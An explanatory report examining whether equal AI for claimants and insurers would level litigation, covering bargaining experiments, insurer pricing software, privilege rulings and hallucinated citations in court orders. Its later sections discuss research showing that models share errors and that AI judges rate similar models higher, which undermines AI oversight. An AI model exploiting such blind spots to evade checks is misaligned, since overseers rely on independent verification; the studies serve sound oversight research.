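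If the claimant and the insurer cannot agree, they go to trial, where a better model helps again, whereas two colleagues who cannot agree on a price for a bicycle keep what they have. A stronger AI can therefore improve both the insurer's prospects at trial and its share of the gains from settling.

On the other hand, a judge can use evidence and legal rules to reject an argument, however skilfully an AI presents it, whereas a used bicycle has no correct price. The bargaining studies measure who got more money, so they don't show whether the party with the better case is likely to lose to the party with the better model.

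### Who can use which models

Outside experiments, the gap depends first on what AI developers release. A developer can publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it, or keep the weights and sell access. Some systems are not released at all. In May 2026, Epoch AI's list of models included an unreleased research system for mathematics from Google DeepMind. A developer may also give selected customers a new model first, or reserve some of its abilities for them. If an insurer is one of those customers and the claimant is not, the claimant cannot close the gap just by spending more. Sharp and colleagues add that trade restrictions could one day lead companies to sell weaker "export versions" abroad.

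Among the models on general sale, the most expensive version seems to offer little advantage over the standard one. GPT-5.5 Pro scores only about one point higher than the standard GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index, well within the margin of error. The differences among cheaper models are larger. GPT-5.4 mini and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano score about 7 and 10 points below GPT-5.4, respectively. A claimant who can pay for a standard model is therefore much closer to the insurer in model strength than one who uses the cheapest.

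Open-weight models give people another way to get capable AI. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and 7 points. By this measure the gap is fairly small, but it has not been shrinking. It is also slightly larger than the gap between the two models in Project Deal, about 7 points on the same index.

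Other estimates of the lag vary. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that the private benchmarks may make open models look worse than they are, because testers often access the models through outside companies that may not run them well. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, two newer results put the lag at 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity and about 7 months for understanding photographs of furniture assembly.

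Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, they wrote in August that the latest open models could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had driven Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. These claims are compatible, since a model can be good enough for much commercial work and still trail on the hardest tests. None of the estimates measures legal work.

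A lag in months can also hide a larger difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of benchmark results, which a closed model had reached only 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model had already reached 60. A claimant who waits a few months may get a model as good as the insurer's present one, but by then the insurer will probably have a newer one.

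### When a small gap matters

For many tasks, a difference of this size should not matter. If both models can read a standard medical report correctly, the better one has no advantage. But small differences in reliability add up over longer tasks. Suppose an analysis takes 100 steps, and one uncorrected error at any step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes the analysis correctly 37 percent of the time. At 98 percent per step, the figure is 13 percent. Checking the work would narrow the difference but use more computing time, which the claimant may not be able to afford.

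A modest advantage also affects settlements. In the earlier case, where both sides pay $0.10 a unit and can spend what they like, giving the insurer a model that does 25 percent more useful work per dollar raises its chance of winning from 50 to 56 percent. The range of settlements that both sides prefer to trial shifts from $25,000–$75,000 to about $19,800–$69,100. If they settle in the middle of the range, the claimant receives about $5,600 less.

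Nobody knows how much a gap of four months, or 8 points on an index, affects a model's usefulness for legal work, so the 25 percent is only an illustration. But it shows why the two sides would value the same advantage differently. The claimant might not notice she had lost $5,600. An insurer with 1,000 such claims would gain $5.6 million, which could pay for the best model available and the staff to run it.

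Liang and Xu found some evidence that a minimum level of ability prevents the worst outcomes. One side accepted terms that would lose it money in 19.2 percent of negotiations between the weakest models, but in only 0.6 percent between mid-range models and none between the best. GPT-5-mini, one of the mid-range models, still got a smaller share than GPT-5.2. A reasonably good model may therefore protect a claimant from a terrible settlement but get her less than the insurer's model would have.

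### A guaranteed baseline or matched opponents

Sharp and colleagues discuss one proposed remedy, "universal basic agency", which would entitle every citizen to a certain level of help from an AI agent. A government could provide the agent itself or subsidise private ones, and the law could require the agent to act only in its user's interest. They leave open how good the agent would need to be. They also warn that if a government chose a single provider, the public could become dependent on it and competition could suffer.

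A baseline of assistance would fit the European idea of equality of arms, but it would have to rise with opponents' capabilities, or the claimant would again be at a substantial disadvantage. Suppose the state gives the claimant 20,000 units of work, and she cannot afford more. If the insurer pays $1 a unit, she wins about 45 percent of the time. If the insurer's cost falls to $0.10 a unit, the insurer buys far more work and her chance of winning drops to 14 percent, even though her own help has not changed.

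People could also pool their resources. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines the agents of 10,000 residents jointly naming a price for accepting pollution from a factory. Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Claimants with similar disputes against one insurer might share the cost of analysing its standard contract or the medical expert it favours. They would need to find one another first, and pooling would help less with questions specific to one person's injury.

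Pattison and colleagues mention another remedy, proposed by other researchers, in which agents would carry credentials and deal only with agents of similar capability. They do not expect an easy solution. The idea suits a marketplace, where a buyer can refuse a seller with a much stronger agent and look elsewhere, but an injured claimant cannot choose a different insurer to sue. To reduce the gap, a court would have to give her a better model or limit the insurer's.

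Such a limit would be hard to enforce. The court would need to know which models the insurer had used, how many copies it had run and for how long, including before the claim began. Matching the models by their benchmark scores would not be enough, as the contest between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro shows. A limit could also make the judgment less accurate. If the records ran to thousands of pages and only the stronger model would have found the claimant's old back complaint in them, the judge would never hear about it.

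## Equal models with unequal data, skill and legal rights

Even if a court could give the claimant and the insurer the same model and computing time, the insurer would still have its records of thousands of similar claims. Its staff would also have more practice instructing the AI, and its lawyers might find it easier to keep that work private. The second premise of the parity argument, that equal AI makes the parties about equally effective, holds only if these differences are small.

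### Private records and the price of an injury

Most injury claims end in private settlements, so someone with a broken leg can't look up what similar claims settled for, the way someone selling a ten-year-old car can look up what similar cars cost. That is why Engstrom expects the settlement records that repeat players hold to matter so much.

His main example is Colossus, a program that most large American car and property insurers have used to price injury claims. Before Allstate first adopted it in the 1990s, an insurer's claims adjuster would typically add up the medical bills, multiply by two or three, and then correct the figure using experience and recent verdicts. With Colossus, the adjuster answers many questions about the injury, treatment, prognosis and lost wages, as well as whether fault is clear, whether the claimant wore a seat belt, and who her lawyer and doctor are. The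 program uses about 10,000 rules and a large database of claims to produce a severity score. It then converts the score into a recommended settlement range, using figures specific to that insurer. At some companies, adjusters need a supervisor's approval to offer an amount above the range.

An insurer can lower its offers through the conversion from score to dollars. Engstrom collects allegations that some insurers left large settlements and verdicts out of the data, or cut every figure by 10 to 20 percent. A former Allstate claims manager testified that when she helped build the database for Kentucky in 1995, she was told to omit jury awards and any settlement above $50,000. Claimants see only the offer, so they cannot detect either practice.

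The consulting firm McKinsey helped Allstate introduce the program and later reported that payments had fallen by about 20 percent on the claims the program evaluated. This is weak evidence because McKinsey was reviewing its own client's project, and some of the fall may have come from catching exaggerated claims. Engstrom accepts that Colossus probably reduced fraud and made offers more consistent. Regulators who investigated Allstate found no systemic underpayment, although in 2010 the company agreed to a $10 million settlement and to changes in how it used the program.

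Lawyers for injured people could have refused the lower offers and gone to trial, but few did. In 2005 the median jury award in a car-accident case was about $17,000. The lawyer's fee from that would be around $5,500, too little to pay for a trial against a large insurer. AI could reduce this obstacle. If it made small trials much cheaper to prepare, a lawyer could afford to reject an offer that was 20 percent too low. The lawyer would still have to know that the offer was too low, and the client would have to be able to wait for the trial.

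### Settling the strong claims and fighting the weak ones

Walmart went further and developed software with the law firm Ogletree Deakins and the technology company LegalMation for recurring disputes such as falls in shops and employment claims. According to Engstrom, the software reportedly drafts court papers and predicts how a case will end and what it would cost to fight, taking into account who the plaintiff's lawyer is. LegalMation claims that one law firm cut the time for pleadings and initial document requests from 6–8 hours per case to less than one. A plaintiff can now get much of the same drafting help from a chatbot, but the chatbot doesn't have records like Walmart's to base predictions on.

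A company that can predict outcomes can settle strong claims early and fight weak ones to judgment, which Engstrom calls the "litigation of losers". Suppose an insurer faces 1,000 claims for $100,000 each. Half have an 80 percent chance of winning at trial and the other half a 20 percent chance. If the insurer takes 100 claims to trial at random, the claimants win about 50 of them. If it can sort strong from weak with 90 percent accuracy and tries 100 claims it has sorted as weak, they win about 26. Although the claims are the same, the court records make a typical one look worth $26,000 rather than $50,000.

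Those records would mislead the claimant's AI too. A model that had read every published judgment would undervalue her claim, however well it reasoned. It could allow for insurers choosing which cases to fight, but it would have to guess how well they choose.

Selection also shapes the law, as Galanter expected. In several states, a judge decides whether an award is reasonable by comparing it with past awards for similar injuries. Low awards in weak cases can therefore reduce what people with strong cases receive years later.

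The size of this effect is uncertain. Engstrom and Gelbach questioned whether outcome prediction worked well enough even to change where parties choose to sue, because court data are expensive to assemble and confidential settlements leave large gaps in them. Those obstacles are smaller for a company that has its own records, but much of the evidence about Walmart's software comes from the businesses that built it. Engstrom also notes that a defendant with private information sometimes has a reason to share it, since a plaintiff who learns her case is weak may settle and save both sides a trial.

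All of this evidence is older than current language models. Engstrom's chapter appeared in February 2023, about two months after the release of ChatGPT, and McKinsey's figure dates from 2010 or earlier. General-purpose models could since have shifted the advantage in either direction. Trial lawyers used to publish guides on which medical details raised a claim's value in Colossus, and a chatbot can give anyone that kind of advice. But a language model could also make an insurer's private records more valuable by reading decades of adjusters' notes and medical reports, which older software could use only after someone had reduced them to answers on a form. It is uncertain which effect is larger.

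### The same agent with different instructions

Each side also has to tell its AI what to do. *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025) tested how much these instructions matter by having people write them for AI agents that bargained over a used Toyota. The seller could otherwise trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so the agents were dividing the $4,000 difference. If they failed to agree, neither side got any of it.

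Each participant wrote one set of instructions for a buyer's agent and another for a seller's. The researchers showed them examples of good and bad instructions and let them run as many practice negotiations as they liked. Everyone had the same information and the same goal, because the bonus depended only on how much of the $4,000 their agents captured. According to eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, 299 people took part, all their agents ran on the same model, and the researchers paired buyers' agents with sellers' agents in a round-robin tournament of negotiations lasting up to 12 rounds. Another 304 people bargained with each other directly, for comparison. (eLLMo sells simulated customers built from written descriptions, so it benefits from the idea that instructions matter.)

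About 73 percent of the variation in how the agents split the money depended on who had written the buyer's and seller's instructions, taken together, rather than on randomness in the language model's output. The writers' measured characteristics, such as demographics, personality and negotiating experience, explained about 17 percent of the variation, and the text of the instructions explained about 63 percent. These percentages overlap, so they cannot be added together.

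Outcomes were no more alike when people delegated to identical agents than when they bargained directly. eLLMo reports that the variance was 16.5 percent higher with agents, though the standard deviation was only about 8 percent higher. The pattern of deals changed more, with even splits making up about 35 percent of deals between people and 14 percent of those between agents. Female sellers did worse than male sellers when they bargained in person, but women's agents did better than men's, even though the agents had no information about who had written their instructions.

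Imas and colleagues call the ability to make an agent pursue one's goal "machine fluency". In the earlier example with a settlement range of $25,000 to $75,000, the injured claimant loses $5,000 if weaker instructions get her 40 percent of the range instead of half. She will probably write such instructions only once, while the insurer can try several versions on different claims and keep whichever costs it least.

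The experiment may overstate the problem. Participants earned a bonus of about $2 for an even split, and someone with a $100,000 claim would take more care over her instructions. She could also ask the AI to interview her and write them itself. *Agentic Interactions* (Bronevetsky, 2026), a set of notes on a talk Imas gave about the study, predicts that the differences will shrink as developers train agents specifically to negotiate, because the agents will respond more to the goal and less to the wording. But Imas and colleagues found that switching to better models made little difference. Bronevetsky also points out that outcomes could vary much more when people want different things, as they do in real disputes. Everyone in the experiment wanted the same thing, whereas a claimant has to explain how much a quick payment matters to her.

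#### Why aggressive instructions may not help

In Project Deal, Anthropic's employees traded their belongings through Claude, and Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to the results. This apparently contrary finding is compatible with the car experiment's, partly because aggression is only one of the things instructions can cover. Participants in that experiment could also specify an opening price, a pattern of concessions and a response to a final offer.

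The experiments also differed in who wrote the instructions. In Project Deal, Anthropic set up each agent using Claude's interview with the employee, which probably removed much of the difference in skill that Imas and colleagues were measuring. Project Deal also had few people trading many kinds of goods, so it could have missed a modest effect.

An aggressive agent may lose as much from failed deals as it gains from better terms. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between agents whose instructions participants wrote. According to MIT Sloan, cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse, though many entrants had expected a ruthless agent to do best. Aggressive agents sometimes won better terms but failed to reach a deal more often. Suppose an agent gets 60 percent of the surplus when it reaches a deal, but reaches one in only 80 percent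 of its negotiations. It would average 48 percent of the surplus, the same as an agent that gets 50 percent and reaches a deal 96 percent of the time.

These results suggest that a court or legal aid office could reduce the gap in skill by providing a well-tested interview that turns a person's answers into instructions, as Anthropic did, instead of leaving her with an empty text box. Someone would still have to make sure the interview included the right questions about her injury and what she needed from a settlement.

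### Who may give legal advice

Two people using the same model may also get different help because of the law. American states restrict the practice of law to licensed lawyers. Definitions vary, but they usually include applying the law to one person's circumstances and exclude explaining it in general. A claimant may represent herself and ask a chatbot anything. The legal risk falls mainly on a company that offers her a tool for deciding whether to accept an offer of $35,000 or which legal claims to bring.

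The insurer's lawyers can use the same tool with little risk of this kind, because a licensed lawyer takes responsibility for the advice. A cautious developer might therefore sell law firms a version that recommends a course of action, and give the public one that explains the options and suggests seeing a lawyer. The underlying models would be equal, but the claimant would get less useful help when she most needed it.

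One argument for these rules is that someone who follows bad advice from a lawyer can complain to a regulator or sue for malpractice, while her options after bad advice from a chatbot are less clear. The rules also haven't stopped people without lawyers from using AI, judging by the signs of it in the complaints they file. How much the rules restrict AI depends on how states apply them to general-purpose chatbots and how cautious developers are.

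### Whether an opponent can read the conversation

To get good advice, the claimant has to tell the AI about the weak points in her case. She might ask whether her old back complaint will hurt her claim, or admit that she would settle for $30,000. If the insurer could obtain that conversation, her use of the AI would help the insurer. In February 2026, two federal courts ruled differently on whether such conversations are protected from disclosure.

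In one case, Bradley Heppner, a criminal defendant in New York, had used Claude after receiving a grand jury subpoena. The FBI searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges, according to HSF Kramer's *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026). In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read the documents. Neither he nor the parties had found an earlier case on the question.

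Heppner had relied on two protections. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and Rakoff held that it did not cover exchanges with a publicly available AI platform. The work-product doctrine protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff held that it did not apply either, because Heppner conceded that he had not been acting on his lawyers' instructions. The documents also did not reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time, according to the International Bar Association's *In initial rulings, US federal courts split*.

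The other case, *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), was an employment suit in Michigan. Sohyon Warner represented herself, and the companies she sued asked the court to make her hand over material about her use of AI tools. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused, holding that work-product protection applied. Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes* quotes his reasoning that AI programs "are tools, not persons". He wrote that if uploading information to one removed the protection, hardly any modern way of drafting documents would be protected.

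Above the Law, a legal news site, suggests that the rulings may be consistent. Warner was acting as her own advocate, whereas Heppner had lawyers and used Claude without their direction. The federal rule for civil cases also expressly covers material that a party prepares herself, and Heppner's case was criminal. If that is the right distinction, a claimant with no lawyer has reasonable protection in a federal civil case. A claimant who has a lawyer but consults a chatbot on her own has less certain protection. The insurer's position is safest, because its lawyers direct the AI work from the beginning. Neither ruling binds other courts, so a claimant cannot be sure which approach her judge will follow.

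Protecting the conversation would let her discuss the back complaint freely with her AI before she is questioned, as the insurer's staff can with their lawyers. She still could not hide the complaint, because the work-product doctrine covers documents prepared for a case but not the underlying facts. The insurer could ask her about her medical history under oath.

If the doctrine protects the claimant's questions to a chatbot, it may also protect the insurer's prediction of what her claim is worth. The US Supreme Court established the doctrine in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), partly so that parties would invest in good legal work without fear that an opponent would take the results. Engstrom and Gelbach ask whether that reasoning still holds when the work is the output of a powerful machine that only one side owns. A court could order the insurer to disclose the prediction, but Engstrom warns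 that such orders would weaken the incentive to build the tools.

Confidential documents that one side gives the other raise a separate problem. Courts often issue protective orders that restrict what the receiving party may do with them. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (2026), a Colorado case with a self-represented plaintiff, the defendant asked for changes to such an order, and Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell had to consider how far it should restrict the use of AI. Under a strict limit on public chatbots, an insurer could still analyse the file on its own secure system while a claimant read hers page by page. With no limit, confidential records could end up with an outside company.

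### Getting facts from the other side

Litigants usually obtain an opponent's private facts through discovery, which AI could improve. Lawyers already use technology-assisted review, in which they label a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant and software learns to classify the rest. Engstrom reports the general view that, when lawyers use it well, it finds about as many relevant documents as human reviewers do, includes fewer irrelevant ones and costs much less.

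How much the claimant gains depends on how much searching the judge orders. If AI cuts the insurer's search costs to a tenth, the judge could order it to search more years of records or more employees' files for the same money. The claimant would then get facts she would not otherwise have had. If the judge orders the same search as before, the insurer keeps the savings and she learns little more.

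The side that holds the documents also controls the software that selects which ones to hand over. A single labelling decision could exclude a whole category of documents. An insurer could also set the software to leave out more irrelevant documents, even if it then missed more relevant ones. Suppose the insurer has 1,000 relevant documents and hands over 700. The claimant's AI can read those 700 as well as the insurer's can, and it might notice an email that mentions a missing report. The claimant could then ask the judge to order the insurer to produce the report. But no model could detect a missing document if nothing in the 700 pointed to it.

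Discovery also comes too late for many claimants. Engstrom estimates that about half of injury claims in which the claimant has a lawyer end before anyone files a lawsuit. He discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Stephen Yeazell for public databases listing the damages claimed, the place of the suit and the settlement amount. An ordinary chatbot could use them to give a claimant a realistic estimate of what her claim is worth. Engstrom thinks such databases are unlikely soon, because so many settlements never appear in court files. For the same reason, the courts couldn't supply the data for a publicly funded prediction tool.

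Equal AI can therefore narrow the gap in how well the two sides reason about facts they both know, such as a scan in the court file or the wording of the policy. The claimant cannot use it to find out what the insurer paid the last 300 people with the same fracture, unless the insurer discloses those payments or a law makes them public. The insurer likewise cannot use it to discover a back complaint that appears in no record and that the claimant has never mentioned.

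## When the models on both sides make the same mistakes

Suppose the insurer's AI misreads the scan of the claimant's fracture and reports a fresh injury as an old one. According to the third premise of the parity argument, the claimant's AI will catch the error. But if both systems were trained on much the same material, her AI may misread the scan too, and the judge will then hear both sides agree on something false.

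Mistakes that different checkers tend to make on the same questions are correlated errors, and a simple model shows how much they matter. Each checker misses a given error with probability e. With probability r, all the checkers share one draw, so they either all catch the error or all miss it. Otherwise each succeeds or fails independently. The probability that two checkers both miss the error is:

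r·e + (1 − r)·e²

If each checker misses 10 percent of errors and r is zero, both miss the same 1 percent of errors. If r is 0.6, both miss the same 6.4 percent. If the court adds its own AI as a third checker, e² becomes e³, and the share that all three miss falls to 0.1 percent when r is zero but only to about 6.0 percent when r is 0.6. Adding more checkers of the same kind cannot bring that last figure below r·e, or 6 percent. Better checkers would help more. If each missed 5 percent of errors and r stayed at 0.6, two checkers would both miss the same 3.1 percent.

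### How often models fail together

In this model, r equals the ordinary correlation between two checkers' misses, which researchers have measured. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) compared models from four families on 50 forecasting questions, scoring each answer as right or wrong. Errors had a correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Here is what those figures would mean for checkers that each miss 10 percent of errors:

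| Checkers | r | Two both miss | Three all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Different models | 0.40 | 4.6% | 4.1% |
| Same model | 0.68 | 7.1% | 6.8% |

By the study's estimate, ten agents running on one model contributed as much as about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2 percent of the time. The table is only a rough guide, because its assumed error rate is far lower than these agents' and because forecasting is different from checking an opponent's report.

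*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar difference when about 15 small models made rough numerical estimates. In three of its four sets of results, errors had a correlation of about 0.9 within a model and 0.6 between models. These figures also reflect the size and direction of each error, so they can't be used directly in the formula. Models from the same family were not measurably more alike than models from different families.

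Two AI systems can also be wrong in different ways, which is less dangerous in court. If one dates the fracture three years too early and the other ten years too early, the judge at least sees a dispute. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two large public sets of multiple-choice results to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In the first set, which covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent if they had picked wrong options at random. In the second, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figures were 60 percent and 33 percent. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions matched, and found that the models tended to depart from human ratings in the same direction.

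The 60 percent figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a value of r, but the two measures can be combined. If different models both get a question wrong 4.6 percent of the time, and agree on the wrong answer in 60 percent of those cases, then on 2.8 percent of all questions the judge sees no disagreement that could reveal the error.

### Whether stronger models err more alike

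Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their mistakes. In the set of 71 models, their regression implies that two models from different companies, both one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer about 74 percent of the time when both were wrong. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points in that set and 7 in the larger one. A court that required the two sides to use different companies' models might therefore gain less independence than it expected. The court also could not always tell from the company names whether two models were independent. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

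Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions by chance, so raw agreement makes accurate models look more alike than they are. Their measure, CAPA, corrects for this:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

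A CAPA score of 0 means that two models are no more alike than unrelated models of the same accuracy, and 1 means that they agree completely. On yes-or-no questions, two unrelated models with 90 percent accuracy should agree 82 percent of the time, because both will be right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent. If they actually agree 91 percent of the time, the score is 0.5. CAPA also accounts for the probability each model gives each option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, and harder questions did not seem to explain much of the rise.

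Stronger models can still reduce the share of errors that both sides miss, even when r rises. Suppose better models cut each side's misses from 10 to 5 percent while r rises from 0.6 to 0.8. The share of errors that both sides miss falls from 6.4 to about 4.1 percent. But the opponent becomes a poorer safeguard against the errors that remain, because when the insurer's AI misses an error, the claimant's AI also misses it 81 percent of the time, up from 64 percent.

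The models in both studies are old, but newer work on legal questions also found shared mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Yet for 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

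That last figure is more encouraging for a court than for anyone taking a vote, because in an adversarial process one AI with the right answer can be enough, as long as it is working for the side that benefits and the judge believes it. But a dispute has two sides rather than 15, so the chance that either side's model has the right answer is lower.

#### What counts as too much agreement

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that any claim that models are too alike depends on how much agreement one expected, and on which models and questions one chose. Kim and colleagues used random choice among the wrong options as their baseline. But a multiple-choice question often has one wrong option that is more tempting than the others, and people answering independently might choose it too.

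*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Some of that correlation would appear even among experts who had nothing in common, because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The paper also notes that the models had probably seen the answers to some questions in training. It suggests that models from different companies might make similar errors because they learn from much of the same internet text, go through similar training on human ratings, and have similar designs.

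Results where many models give the same wrong answer to simple questions are harder to explain away. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them. If every question had been equally hard and the models had erred independently, they would have had to be wrong about half the time to share that many errors. Some questions were no doubt harder than others, which accounts for part of the overlap.

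The reason for a shared mistake determines what a court could do about it. If the claimant's scan is blurred, any two models may misread it, and so may any two doctors. In that case AI hasn't made anything worse, and a different model won't help. If the scan is clear but both models learned the same wrong rule from the same textbooks, a different model or a human radiologist might catch the mistake. This second kind of error is the more serious problem for the parity argument, because human experts may vary more than models do. Kim and colleagues cite research by Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' responses to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did. The same may not be true of reading scans or contracts.

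### Equal sides or independent checks

Models with similar benchmark scores can still differ in how well they bargain, so the surest way to make the sides equal is to give them the same model, as some experiments with AI debaters do. But identical models also provide the least independent checks. Based on the figures in the table, 71 of every 1,000 errors would get past both sides if they used the same model, compared with 46 if they used different ones.

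A court could avoid part of this choice by giving both sides the same two models. The sides would be equal, and an error would survive only if both models missed it, so no more than about 46 in 1,000 would get through. This would cost more, and the claimant would have to decide what to do when one of her models classified the fracture as fresh and the other classified it as old.

Another approach is to have one model do the work in two ways. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models translate descriptions of programming tasks into precise logical statements. When two translations were both wrong, they had the same wrong meaning 25.2 percent of the time if they were in the same formal language and 21.9 percent if they were in different ones. On a second set of tasks, the figure fell from 10.1 to 5.7 percent. The method helps, but most of the shared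 mistakes in the first set remained.

#### A preference for similar models

Giving each side a different model creates another difficulty if an AI also helps to evaluate the arguments, because it may favor the side whose model is more like itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers to 8,707 questions as right or wrong without an answer key. One judge, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family, marked a smaller Qwen model right 71 percent of the time and a model from Meta's Llama family right 67 percent of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51 percent against 41).

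All nine AI judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own. Part of the reason is that accurate models resemble each other, but the relationship remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. The relationship was generally weaker for larger judges. This association cannot prove that similarity caused the higher marks.

Kim and colleagues explain that a model judging answers without an answer key will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer itself, even if it has no favouritism towards the model that gave it. In their data, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

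If the court's AI resembled the insurer's model but not the claimant's, it would be more likely to accept the insurer's mistakes than hers. If all three used the same model, neither side would have this advantage, but the court's AI would probably miss whatever the other two missed.

### Telling a model to attack

A supporter of the parity argument can reply that these studies test models on the wrong task. They mostly asked each model for its own answer, whereas the claimant's AI will have the insurer's report and an instruction to find what is wrong with it. A model might write a false sentence and still find the flaw when told to look for one, just as people catch their own typing mistakes when they proofread. Goel and colleagues note that AI oversight has shown promise on tasks where checking a solution is easier than producing one.

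Instructions can make models disagree. In the prediction-market study, some agents were told to bet against the truth, and their errors had a correlation of −0.33 with those of the honest agents. But an agent can produce a negative correlation without noticing any mistakes. If the honest agents are right 70 percent of the time, an agent that always takes the opposite side will be right only in the 30 percent of cases where they are wrong.

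An AI that attacks everything is of little use to a judge, who must still work out which objections are sound. Suppose the insurer's report makes 100 claims and 10 are false. The claimant's AI, told to attack, objects to 9 of the false claims and 27 of the 90 true ones. It misses only one error, but three-quarters of its 36 objections are wrong. To test whether telling an AI to attack helps, researchers would need to count both sound and unsound objections, and compare an attacker that uses the same model as the report's author with one that uses a different model.

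### Invented cases in judges' orders

Language models sometimes invent court decisions, and lawyers have cited these in their filings. The other side should catch such errors but has sometimes missed them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025) explains that judges in many American state courts rely on lawyers to draft their orders. An invented case can therefore pass from one side's filing into the judge's decision.

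In a Georgia divorce, Nimat Shahid asked the trial court to reopen the case, arguing that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her before he gave notice of the divorce by publication. The court refused, in an order that relied on two decisions that do not exist. On appeal, Watkins (2025), in *Shahid v. Esaam*, wrote that the husband's lawyer appeared to have drafted the order and had cited the same two decisions in an earlier filing. Shahid's side pointed out in its appeal brief that the decisions did not exist. The husband's lawyer did not address this in the reply, where 11 of the 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. The appeals court cancelled the order, required a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500. It suspected that AI had produced the citations but made no finding that it had.

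An opponent caught the error, as is supposed to happen in an adversarial process, but only after the judge had signed the order and Shahid had lost. The State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?* reproduces a 2026 appeal decision in a California dispute over visits to a dog named Kyra, in which a lawyer repeated the other side's false citations. Leslie Munoz's lawyer cited two false authorities in a letter refusing the visits, and the lawyer for her former partner, Joan Pablo Torres Campos, did not check them. The court ruled against Torres and told his lawyer to draft the order. The draft cited both authorities as if they were genuine, and the court approved it.

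Torres's side noticed only during the appeal that the cases were fake. Munoz's lawyer then insisted that they were real, supplied an invented decision date for one of them, and accused the other side of failing to do basic research. The appeals court demanded a copy of the decision, which she could not produce. It sanctioned her but held that Torres had lost the right to complain about false authorities that his own lawyer had put in the order. Munoz said one of the cases came from an article on Reddit that a friend had sent her.

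In a Georgia murder case, a prosecutor used AI to draft filings opposing a new trial for Hannah Payne, who was serving a life sentence, and to draft the judge's order. Nine citations in the order were to decisions that did not exist or did not support the point, according to *Payne v. State* (Land, 2026). Neither side caught the errors, and the Georgia Supreme Court found them and raised them at the hearing. Law&Crime's *'Citations to cases that don't exist'* reports that Payne's lawyer apologised for missing them and said he sometimes did not read all the cases in an opponent's brief. The court cancelled the order and told the trial judge not to let either side's lawyers write the new one. A month later, the state's Court of Appeals found at least one invented case in another order drafted by a lawyer, which the trial judge had also missed, according to *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated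 Mistake* (Berman, 2026).

Two federal judges withdrew orders in July 2025 because of errors that began in their own offices. Neals (2025) told the federal courts' administrative office that an intern in New Jersey had used ChatGPT for research on a shareholder lawsuit against the company CorMedix. The opinion contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of cases. CorMedix's lawyer listed the errors in a letter about three weeks after the opinion came out, and the judge withdrew the opinion the next day, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. Plaintiffs in a separate lawsuit had meanwhile cited the opinion to support their case. Today's General Counsel's *Judge Withdraws Opinion After Fabricated Quotes and Legal Errors Are Exposed* reports that defence lawyers there objected and the plaintiffs stopped relying on it.

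Wingate (2025) acknowledged that a law clerk in Mississippi used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft an order temporarily blocking a state law. The order named people who were not parties and cited a case that did not exist. Magnolia Tribune reports that both sides noticed serious errors. Two days after the order, the state's lawyers consulted the plaintiffs and asked for a correction, and the judge replaced the order the following day.

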